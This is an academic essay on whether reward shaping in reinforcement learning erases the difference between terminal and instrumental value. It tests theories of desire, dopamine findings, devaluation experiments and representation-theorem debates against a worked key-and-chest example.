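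Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, showed that the same preferences also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability. Elliott's *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* (2026) gives Zynda's example with concrete numbers. The example replaces each probability p with 9p + 1, so that degrees of belief run from 1 to 10. It evaluates an option by multiplying each utility by the new degree of belief, subtracting the utility once, and adding up the results.

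Suppose the probability of rain is 0.3. A bet that pays 10 if it rains and nothing otherwise has an expected utility of 3, so the agent prefers it to a certain gain of 2. In the new scheme, the degree of belief in rain is 3.7 and the bet scores 3.7 × 10 − 10 = 27. The certain gain scores 10 × 2 − 2 = 18. Every score is nine times the expected utility, so every preference stays the same. But the degrees of belief in rain and in no rain are 3.7 and 7.3, which add to 11, while certainty is 10. As in shaping, one changes a function that seemed to describe the agent's mind and compensates for the change elsewhere in the calculation.

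Zynda proposed to treat as real no more than what all such representations share, which he took to be the order in which an agent ranks events by likelihood. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, object that this leaves too little, because it becomes meaningless to say that one event is much more likely than another, or that one person is more confident than another. Yet such differences explain, for instance, why people hesitate over some bets and not others.

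Keeping only what all versions have in common loses less with rewards. All the shaped versions of a reward agree on how much better one option is than another, as well as on which is better. In each of them, wandering is worse than fetching the key by 0.8, and the history with the prize is better than the one without it by 18. Someone who keeps only the common features gives up the 10 for opening the chest and little else.

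Meacham and Weisberg reject the basis of the approach. They point out that one can represent a cash machine as a bank teller with a tireless work ethic, but it is still a machine. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes, after a blow to the head, acquires all the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but keeps his own preferences, which they take to be dispositions to behave. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and believes that a certain plan would do so, but he still prefers the plan that keeps her safe. Because his preferences have not changed, the theorem assigns him the same beliefs and desires as before the blow, which he no longer has.

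The objection that no such Holmes could exist adds an assumption that ties beliefs and desires to preferences, and Meacham and Weisberg ask whether this assumption is an empirical claim or a definition. If it is an empirical claim, the evidence for it is poor, because people regularly violate the conditions of the theorems and psychology provides no evidence about the beings, very different from us, who would satisfy them. If it is a definition, the theorem describes "utility*", a technical quantity that may have little to do with desire.

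Premise 3 can also be read as either an empirical claim or a definition. Read as an empirical claim, it means that agents with the same dispositions never differ in what they value for its own sake, and the chest task offers no evidence for that. Read as a definition, it makes the conclusion a claim about "terminal value*", which is whatever one can infer from dispositions. It is then unsurprising that terminal value* lacks features that dispositions don't determine. The evidence about human irrationality matters less here, because the argument assumes an agent that behaves optimally. The case of Holmes still applies, since two such agents might produce the same behaviour through different processes.

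There are gentler responses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* grants that an agent's actual beliefs and desires might differ from those in the theorem, but finds that inference to the best explanation still points towards the expected utility representation. The corresponding argument for the original reward is that one treasure explains many detours. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, wants to reverse the order, starting with degrees of belief that are justified independently, as attempts to be close to the truth, and deriving from them what an agent ought to prefer.

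### When two descriptions say the same thing

Elliott looks for a middle way between treating every numerical difference as real and treating none as real if the preferences agree. On this account, two theories are equivalent if relabelling the values of each psychological quantity in the first gives a quantity in the second, and the relabelled quantities still produce the same preferences. Zynda's example passes this test because 9p + 1 just relabels each probability p.

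An example with utilities that vary between states fails. Suppose that rain and sunshine are equally likely and that a prize has a utility of 10 in both. Probabilities of 0.2 for rain and 0.8 for sunshine give the same preferences if the prize has a utility of 25 in rain and 6.25 in sunshine, since 0.2 × 25 and 0.8 × 6.25 both equal 5, as does 0.5 × 10. But relabelling cannot turn the single utility of 10 into two different numbers. Elliott concludes that the two descriptions are of different minds.

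Elliott does not discuss rewards, but the test can be applied to them. In the original chest task, wandering and waiting both have a reward of 0. After V*-shaping, their rewards are −0.8 and −1. If the reward for a step is a psychological quantity in its own right, the original and shaped rewards describe different minds, because two steps that had equal rewards now have different ones. If the relevant quantity is instead the return of a complete history, they describe the same mind, because shaping subtracts 8 from every return and so only relabels them. Whether the two rewards describe the same mind therefore depends on whether terminal value belongs to steps or to histories, which the test doesn't decide.

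### A conventional zero

Even if we accept the argument, it does not follow that the agent has no ends or that its ends are a fiction. Surveyors can measure altitude from sea level or from the floor of a valley. Their choice determines whether a hut is at zero, but the mountain is real either way, and its summit is still 300 metres above the hut.

Shaping can shift the zero point of value by a different amount in each state, whereas a change in sea level shifts all heights equally. V*-shaping preserves the gaps in value between actions in the same state, but it removes the differences in optimal value between states. For example, the values of "no key" and "key" go from 8 and 10 to 0 and 0.

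The shaped reward still favors having the key when the agent can choose whether to have it. Suppose the agent first comes to a door where it can enter the room with or without the key. The reward for this step includes 0.9 times the old value of the state it leads to, and the door's potential affects both choices equally. Entering with the key therefore comes out ahead by 0.9 × (10 − 8) = 1.8, as it does under the original reward. The comparison disappears only when there is no choice to make, as when a person is glad to have been born with a good ear for music. Someone who accepts premise 3 will say that nothing is missing, but others will say that being glad of something is part of valuing it, and that the argument leaves this out.

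A feature can also be real without being common to all descriptions. When two rods are joined end to end, their lengths in metres add. If we instead recorded a length of m metres as 10 to the power of m, the numbers would multiply. Elliott points out that Hooke's law, which relates the force on a spring to how far it stretches, would take a different form on such a scale, though springs would behave as before. Addition on the metre scale still represents something real about rods, even though the other scale uses multiplication. The reward of 10 for the treasure might likewise be correct within one way of writing rewards, such as one that attaches rewards only to certain events. Anyone who claims this would have to say what the 10 represents and why the agent's dispositions do not determine it.

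### Ngo's doubts

The AI researcher Richard Ngo doubts the distinction for reasons unrelated to shaping. He asks us to imagine sorting genes into "instrumental" ones, which help an organism reproduce, and "terminal" ones, which evolution passes on for their own sake. The genes for chlorophyll would count as terminal because they hardly ever change, and other genes do evolve in ways that help to pass them on. The classification therefore makes good predictions, even though no genes are actually terminal. Some genes are hard to replace because they came first and so many others now depend on them.

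Ngo thinks that human values grow in the same way. People start with some early values and find strategies for achieving them, and these strategies harden into goals that lead to further strategies. He would describe the result in terms of which goals have power over others and which are easiest to replace, without a special class of terminal goals. He also thinks that new values form through the process of gathering resources, whereas on the usual picture an agent first gathers resources and later spends them on what it really values. In practice, he thinks an agent's existing goals should cooperate and develop compromises.

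Several people replied that his own description keeps the distinction, since it begins with early values and the means to achieve them. One compared goals to the staff of a company. The founders hire people to help them and dismiss those who no longer do, but some employees become hard to remove and end up shaping the company. The founders would presumably prevent this if they could do so without giving anything up, which suggests that when a goal becomes hard to remove, the original goals are being pursued imperfectly. Another objected that many people work for money for years without ever coming to love their jobs, but can love other things the first time they try them.

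The reply most relevant to shaping is that only instrumental goals depend on beliefs about their consequences. Someone who eats spinach because it is healthy will stop if they learn that it isn't, but someone who eats chocolate for its taste needs no such belief. An instrumental goal can also rest on a factual mistake, which a terminal goal cannot. By this test, the key is a means under both the original reward and the transition form, because an agent that learns the chest is empty, and plans accordingly, stops fetching the key in either case.

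Hardened goals of the kind Ngo describes would fail the test, and the failure would be visible in behaviour. An agent that had come to want the key for its own sake would keep collecting keys to empty chests, like the agent with a bonus of 2 for every step that ends with the key. No potential can change behaviour in this way. Ngo's doubts are therefore compatible with there being a fact about what an agent values. They suggest that this fact is a matter of degree, changes as the agent develops, and concerns how the agent's goals depend on one another.

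## What inside an agent could fix the distinction

The argument that the distinction between terminal and instrumental value depends on representation relies on the assumption that an agent's behaviour determines what it terminally values. Without that assumption, something inside an agent might determine its terminal values, even for two agents that always behave alike. Philosophers and cognitive scientists have proposed several candidates for this internal feature, mostly with humans and other animals in mind.

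We can try each proposal on two agents in the chest task, one with the original reward and one with the transition form of the V*-shaped reward. Each has a component that issues rewards, a table of learned values and a learning signal, the temporal-difference error, that corrects the table. Once both agents have learned the task, they contain these numbers:

| | Original agent | Shaped agent |
|---|---|---|
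| Rewards for fetch, wander, open, wait | −1, 0, 10, 0 | 0, −0.8, 0, −1 |
| Learned values of "no key" and "key" | 8 and 10 | 0 and 0 |
| Learning signals for fetch, wander, open, wait | 0, −0.8, 0, −1 | 0, −0.8, 0, −1 |

The learning signals are the same, so a criterion can separate the agents only if it refers to the rewards or the learned values.

### Desire and the reward system

In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), the philosopher Timothy Schroeder identifies intrinsic desires with states of the brain's reward system. On his view, to desire something for its own sake is to represent it as a reward, which is whatever triggers a certain kind of learning. Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, repeats an example from a later book by Arpaly and Schroeder, in which Juan, an inexperienced dancer, takes the right step and his partner smiles. If his brain responds with a positive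 learning signal, he desires the smile or something it stands for, such as approval. The desire is a lasting feature of how the system is organised, so he has it even while he sleeps.

By this criterion, the original agent desires the treasure. It also has an aversion to fetching the key, since Arpaly and Schroeder assign aversions to a parallel punishment system. The shaped agent has no desires in this task, because none of its rewards is positive. It has only two aversions, to wandering and to waiting.

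That verdict assumes that the shaped agent stores one number for each step. Its designer could instead build the reward component from three parts, one for each term of the transition form. When this agent opens the chest, the treasure contributes 10 and leaving "key" contributes −10. Schroeder's test for desire is whether representations of a thing contribute to reward signals, and here representations of the treasure do. Two shaped agents with identical rewards can therefore have different desires if their reward components are built differently.

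Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Three Faces of Desire* describes a further condition. A representation is an intrinsic desire only if it can keep producing reward signals even without its association with other things. The key fails this test in the original agent because its learned value fades when the chest is empty. In the three-part shaped agent, getting the key contributes 9 however long the chest has been empty, so the agent desires the key for its own sake. The agent is also averse to holding the key, which contributes −10 at the next step and, after discounting, cancels the 9. Schroeder could accept this result because his theory doesn't require every desire to show in behaviour.

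The reviewer's main complaint is that the theory puts intrinsic desires in the wrong place. Desire for food varies with appetite, so Schroeder treats it as instrumental and lets it serve a standing desire to keep blood sugar and other quantities at their set points. But a hungry child who reaches for a roll hardly wants it only as a means to that. Shaping makes the dispute harder to settle. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, discuss theories on which animals compare their current internal state with a desired one. Let d(s) be an animal's hunger, measured as its distance from the set point. One possible reward pays the animal for becoming less hungry, and another penalises it for being hungry:

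d(s) − d(s')  or  −(1 − γ)d(s')

Rewarding an animal for each reduction in its hunger d is equivalent to penalizing it by (1 − γ)d at each step and shaping that penalty with −d as the potential. Suppose γ = 0.9 and a meal permanently reduces hunger from 10 to 4. The reward for reducing hunger gives 6 once. Under the penalty alone, the animal loses 0.4 per step instead of 1, and the discounted difference also adds up to 6. An animal that enjoys eating and one that only dislikes hunger can therefore behave identically. Schroeder's criterion distinguishes them, but to apply it we would have to find out which quantity the brain computes.

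Pober accepts Schroeder's view that desires belong to the reward system, but ties them to the reward the system expects instead of the reward it receives. Pober imagines Homer, who remembers loving a chocolate bar as a child. His mouth waters as he unwraps one, but he finds it too sweet. On Schroeder's theory, Homer never wanted this bar and only had a false belief about what would satisfy his desires. Pober thinks Homer plainly wanted it. Desires have to move people before they get what they want, and only the expected reward is active early enough to do that.

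Suppose each of our agents unexpectedly finds a key on the floor, at no cost. Both have a learning signal of 9 − 8 = 1. In the original agent, the signal comes from a rise in expected reward, because the key predicts treasure. In the shaped agent, it comes from received reward, and the key predicts no further reward. Pober's theory therefore also distinguishes between the agents, implying that only the original one desires the treasure.

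Arpaly and Schroeder rejected this option because expectations are predictions, which can be false, while desires can't be. Received reward can't misrepresent how much reward there is, since it constitutes that amount. Pober replies that a desire can have the content of a prediction as long as the agent uses it differently, by trying to make it come true. Whoever is right about desire, the possibility of error distinguishes our agents. If someone empties the chest, the original agent's 10 for "key" becomes a false forecast. The 10 in the shaped agent's reward function can't be false because it isn't a forecast, though it may be a poor design choice.

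### Dopamine as a learning signal

Schroeder's theory relies on the neuroscience of dopamine, a chemical messenger that cells in the midbrain release widely. Pober describes an experiment published by Schultz and colleagues in 1992. Monkeys got apple juice if they pressed the left of two levers when a light blinked. In early trials, the dopamine system became more active when they received the juice. After they had learned the task, it responded to the light instead of the juice.

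Schultz, Dayan and Montague argued in 1997 that this activity is a temporal-difference error. In an example from de Font-Reaulx's slides *Evidentialism about Reward* (2026), a mouse hears a sound and then gets cheese worth 1. At first the cheese is a surprise, so the error is 1 when it arrives. Once the mouse has learned that the sound predicts cheese, the error occurs when it hears the sound.

This shift seems to show reward and learned value as separate things, with the cheese supplying one and the sound acquiring the other. But consider a mouse whose rewards have been shaped with a potential of 1 on the sound. It gets a reward of 1 for hearing the sound and 1 − 1 = 0 for the cheese. If there is no discounting and the sound comes at unpredictable times, these are the learning signals:

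| | First trial: sound, cheese | After learning: sound, cheese |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward, starting value 0 for the sound | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Shaped reward, starting value 0 for the sound | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Shaped reward, starting value −1 for the sound | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

The first trial rules out the second mouse but not the third, whose low initial expectation hides the reward for the sound. By Wiewiora's equivalence, the first and third mice also have the same errors on every trial in between. A recording of the error determines only the sum of the potential and the starting values. To conclude that an animal has the original reward, we have to assume something about its expectations before training, such as that it expects nothing from a new sound. That assumption is sensible for a mouse, but an engineer can build an agent that violates it.

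Even the early response to the juice may not show raw reward. The dopamine cells responded when the monkeys received the juice, before they drank it. Pober suggests that the monkeys had tasted juice before, so the sight of it already predicted the taste.

Researchers also dispute what dopamine signals. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes that dopamine cells respond to novelty and uncertainty, and 14% of them respond to unpleasant stimuli such as pain, at least when the animal seems to have a chance of controlling those stimuli. The reviewer concludes that dopamine may signal opportunities and challenges more than an increase in what one ultimately desires. Berridge argues that dopamine makes cues attractive instead of teaching the animal their value, and Jeong and colleagues argued in 2022 that it conveys which events cause which. Pober thinks these challenges concern where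 the brain computes reward and leave the prediction-error model intact. That seems too optimistic about Jeong and colleagues' proposal, which is a rival account of the signal itself. If the rivals are right, dopamine no longer supports Schroeder's theory, but a temporal-difference error elsewhere in the brain would leave the same ambiguity.

Recording the learned values separately would help more, because they are 8 and 10 in one of our agents and 0 and 0 in the other. *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* (Sripada, 2026) reviews imaging studies in which activity in two brain regions, the ventral striatum and the ventral medial prefrontal cortex, rises with the expected value of goods people see. The same regions respond to food, money, attractive faces and moral outcomes. However, seeing an unexpected good improves a person's prospects, which produces a positive learning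 signal in either kind of agent. A better test would compare people with good and bad prospects at a moment when nothing changes.

### A fixed standard of success

According to Sripada, an agent starts with a reward function, from a designer or from biology, that identifies its intrinsic aims. Everything the agent learns about the value of its actions is relative to that function. In a 2026 talk, *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, he compares the reward function to the objective in any machine learning algorithm. The objective defines success, and the algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to achieve it. Learning cannot supply this standard because it needs one to work towards.

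Sripada uses this view to argue that such agents are never truly responsible for what they do. Suppose an agent's reward function gives 10 for cheese and 0 for grapes. The agent may choose grapes by accident or out of ignorance, but if it acts knowingly and competently, it can only choose cheese. Likewise, an agent whose reward function favours bad actions over good ones can only choose the bad ones when it acts knowingly and competently, and learning can't change this. Adding randomness would only make the agent less predictable. If it learned its reward function, it would need a higher-order reward to guide that learning, and this too would be fixed in advance.

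Another objection is that rewards are like a Bayesian's starting beliefs, which matter less as evidence comes in. Sripada replies that beliefs correspond instead to learned values, and rewards to the fixed rule that scores beliefs for accuracy. Shaping also has a counterpart in his analogy. If a scoring rule gives a weather forecaster an extra 5 points whenever it rains, whatever the forecast, the best forecast doesn't change.

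Our two agents have different intrinsic aims by Sripada's criterion, because they started with different reward functions. But his argument about responsibility doesn't depend on that conclusion. Shaping the cheese agent's rewards with V* gives it 0 for cheese and −10 for grapes, and it still can't knowingly and competently choose grapes. The standard for competent action is the same in every shaped version of the reward, so the argument works equally well if an agent's aims are only what those versions have in common.

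By Sripada's criterion, a quantity counts as a learned value if it is open to learning, even if the programmer called it a reward. Experience can correct V* in the primed learner described earlier, but in the shaped learner V* is part of the standard. Bootstrapped reward shaping falls in between. Its potential is part of the reward but changes as the agent learns, so by this criterion it should count as a learned value.

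In humans, even the standard can change somewhat. Sripada gives the example of a Detroit Lions fan who came to love the team through time spent with his father and displays of athleticism. The team then became a source of reward in its own right. Biology fixes a basis for such attachments rather than a list of rewarded things. This makes the boundary between a learned means and an acquired end harder to find, but an attachment usually differs from V*-shaping because, like the bonus for holding the key, it adds a reward that no later step cancels.

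Some agents have no table of values to compare with their rewards. A policy-gradient method learns the probability of each action directly. In rock, paper, scissors, it might learn to play each move a third of the time. Critics of value-based theories of choice cite these methods as a way to act without value. Sripada replies that the algorithm still uses cumulative reward during learning to determine which probabilities to raise. *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?* (Fox and Loewenstein, 2025) also denies that policy-gradient methods are free of value.

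Take a policy-gradient agent in "no key" that fetches or wanders with equal probability and acts optimally afterwards. With the original reward, the returns are 8 and 7.2, and with the shaped reward they are 0 and −0.8. A standard update multiplies each return by how strongly it should push the probability of fetching. The average push is

original: 0.5 × 0.5 × 8 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 7.2 = 0.2

shaped: 0.5 × 0.5 × 0 − 0.5 × 0.5 × (−0.8) = 0.2

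On average, the two rewards train the agent in the same way. If training succeeds and the designer then removes the reward component, only the action probabilities remain, and these can be identical. In that case, nothing inside the trained agents shows which reward each one had, so anyone who still attributes different aims to them must appeal to their history.

A brain may have the opposite problem of too many values. *Computational models of adaptive behavior and prefrontal cortex* (2021), a review of how the brain adapts to changing environments, proposes that several kinds of value compete for control and that the brain never combines them into one utility function. Sripada answers that an agent can use value to decide which system to follow, based on each system's past accuracy, speed and use of resources, even if their outputs are in different formats.

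Competition between systems also limits how freely one can shape. Suppose one system in a brain uses the original reward and scores wandering at 7.2, while another uses the shaped reward and scores fetching at 0. If the brain picks the higher number, it wanders. The systems need compatible potentials for their scores to be comparable. This internal fact matters, but it fixes only how the systems relate to each other, because shaping all of them with the same potential would change no choice.

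### Food that has lost its value

Behavioural experiments can show whether an animal evaluates an action separately from its outcome. In a classic experiment that Adams and Dickinson published in 1981, rats pressed a lever for one kind of food pellet and got another kind regardless of what they did. The researchers then taught each rat to dislike one of the two kinds by pairing it with a drug that causes nausea. When the rats got the lever back, but no food, those that had learned to dislike the pellets they used to work for pressed less than those that had learned to dislike the other kind.

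Because the test included no food, the rats could not discover during it that pressing now led to something bad. They had to combine two things they had learned separately: pressing produces this food, and this food is bad. An animal that stored only a single value for pressing would have kept pressing. Adams found in 1982 that rats did this after long training. Those that had earned 100 pellets pressed less after the food lost its value, but those that had earned 500 did not. Such habits are harder to produce in people, and De Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts in 2018.

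We can run the experiment on our agents by making the treasure food and having nausea lower the reward for reaching it by 10. Opening the chest now gives the original agent 0 and the shaped agent 0 − 10 = −10. Each agent would get the same reward for opening an empty chest, so both stop fetching the key if they plan ahead. Devaluation measures the effect of a change in reward, and shaping preserves such effects.

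The result would differ if the loss of appetite multiplied the reward by zero. The original agent's 10 would become 0. A shaped agent that stored a single 0 for opening the chest would still have 0, so it would keep fetching the key. A shaped agent that stored the three parts separately would lose the 10 and keep the −10, so it would stop fetching the key. Devaluation can therefore reveal whether an agent represents the reward for an outcome separately. But it only distinguishes agents that behave differently after devaluation, so it can't separate true behavioural duplicates.

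In 1992, Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for food and then tested them when they were full, again without giving them any food. They pressed less only if they had previously eaten that food while full. A rat apparently has to learn from experience what a food is worth to it in a given bodily state. So the value of the food, which looks like the terminal value in these experiments, is itself an estimate that can be out of date.

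### How an agent divides its options

Aronowitz thinks that looking only at rewards and learned values leaves something out. She starts from what she calls the simple reward theory. On this theory, valuing something means experiencing reward in the presence of states linked to its existence or well-being. By this criterion, an agent with the original reward in the original chest task values the treasure, but an agent with the shaped reward doesn't.

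Suppose the chest contains a prize of 20 with probability p, and opening it is still the best choice. The shaped reward for finding the prize is then 20 − 20p, which is 10 if the odds are even and 0 if the prize is certain. The simple reward theory therefore implies that the agent values the prize less the more it can count on getting it. Few people would say that a child values cake less because she knows there will be some. The theory works better if the reward signal doesn't already include expectations.

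Aronowitz has a different worry about it. Agents have to divide the possibilities into options before they can assign values to them, and she argues that some of their values lie in this division. Her main example is Masha, who grew up religious and is now an atheist. Masha no longer cares about dietary law, but when she plans lunch she still asks herself whether to have meat or dairy. Aronowitz describes her as ambivalent, with part of her still holding the old values.

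The rival explanation is that a division merely reflects values located elsewhere. To test it, Aronowitz asks whether reward is prior to the division in two ways. Reward is causally prior if the agent or its designer starts with the reward and derives the division from it. It is informationally prior if we can learn as much about the division from the reward and the agent's circumstances as we could from anything, but can learn less about the reward from the division. Reward is prior in both ways for a robot that walks through hedge mazes. Its designer first fixes a reward for getting out and then picks the simplest map that serves this purpose. A robot that trims the hedges would need a map that includes their height.

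Aronowitz argues that human divisions fail the tests because they have other sources. In one study, French and German speakers watched videos and pressed a key when a new event began. French speakers were more likely to press it when a moving person changed direction, in line with a difference between the languages. This is good evidence that something besides reward affects how people divide events. It is weaker evidence about values, since people can habitually notice turns without caring about them. Aronowitz relies on cases like Masha's to support the claim about values, and she says she knows of no experiment on whether past values survive in this way.

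We can use Aronowitz's tests to compare rewards with learned values. In the original agent, the rewards and dynamics determine the values of 8 and 10, but many other rewards would give the same values, so reward is informationally prior. The same is true of the shaped agent, with its values of 0 and 0. The informational test identifies the reward within each agent, but gives no reason to prefer one agent's reward as a description of the other. Causal priority favours the original reward if the designer started from it. But Aronowitz points out that designers can also start from behaviour. Someone who builds a robot vacuum cleaner wants it to roam the room and collect dust. They look for a reward that produces this behaviour, and could pick any shaped version.

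Both our agents divide possibilities in the same way, since both distinguish having the key from not having it. If this gives them some latent concern with keys, they share it. Aronowitz limits her thesis to agents whose divisions have partly independent sources, and excludes ideal agents, so it may not apply to either of ours. Her point still affects the premise that behaviour fixes terminal value. Following Thoma, she notes that we can infer an agent's preferences from its choices only if we already know what it takes its options to be. If Masha picks a cheese sandwich, she may have chosen dairy over meat or something mild over something spicy. Even a behaviourist account of an agent's values therefore needs at least one fact about how the agent represents its situation. The shaping theorem assumes that fact, because it compares rewards over one fixed set of states and actions.

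### Reward as evidence

All these views treat reward as at least part of what the agent is after, which de Font-Reaulx denies. He thinks researchers give reward two roles, updating an agent's values and being what the agent tries to maximise, and that nothing in animals plays both. Innate signals such as the taste of sugar are simple enough for the first role. But if they were also the goal, love and science would be mere means to them, and the best life would be spent pressing a button that produces them. Acquired goals such as proving a theorem seem better suited to the second role, but we would then have to explain how people learn new goals when learning already requires something to aim at.

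His solution is to treat reward signals as evidence about a hidden quantity that the mind aims at, which he calls basic value. A reward signal gives information about basic value the way light on the retina gives information about distance. Reflection can correct this evidence, as when someone wants a doughnut, reads that it has 600 calories and wants it less. Pressing a button for reward would produce misleading evidence, like an optical illusion one has set up oneself.

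In the formal version, a hidden parameter θ fixes the basic value u of each step, and the agent learns about θ from the signals it receives. The ordinary theory is the special case in which the signal always equals the basic value. Under standard assumptions, temporal-difference learning still finds the right values if the signal is correct on average for each step, but it fails if the signal is systematically misleading, as when basic value lies in healthy eating and the signal tracks sugar.

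A shaped signal is also systematically misleading, but harmless. Suppose that the basic value of each step in the chest task is the original reward. An agent that takes the V*-shaped reward at face value gets evidence that opening the chest is worth 0, when it is worth 10. Its learned values are too low by 8 and 10, yet it always makes the right choice. An agent that knows about the shaping can add back the missing amounts and arrive at the correct values. The two agents receive the same rewards and behave alike, but only the second has an accurate idea of what the treasure is worth.

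De Font-Reaulx's view therefore allows the original and shaped agents to want the same thing. It also allows a third possibility, that the shaped agent has a different basic value and its signal is accurate. To choose between these descriptions, we need to know what the shaped agent's signals are evidence of. He defines basic value by its role in the mind, as a quantity that regulates motivation in proportion to its size, and says that this requires no value in the outside world. For example, we could explain everything that a man who pursues holiness does, even if nothing is holy.

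This definition may not be enough. Shaping changes the learned values but not the differences that guide our agents' choices. If motivation also had an absolute strength, so that an agent moved faster in states with a higher learned value, the original agent would hurry and the shaped one would not, so they would no longer behave alike. For true duplicates, the definition seems to leave open the same question that shaping does, unless the way an agent interprets its signals provides a further fact.

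In his dissertation, *The Pursuit of Value*, de Font-Reaulx says that rational agents estimate the value of an option rather than determine it, just as they do with its weight. He concludes from this that nothing has terminal or instrumental value "full stop", because every motivational state aims to track the same quantity, expected basic value. On this view, wanting a key and wanting treasure are both estimates, and either can be wrong.

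The conclusion is more radical about desires than about their objects. His model still separates the basic value of a single step from the expected value of what follows, so one can ask how much of the key's value comes from each. A designer can also shape basic value itself, and then the same question arises about the quantity that the signals are meant to indicate.
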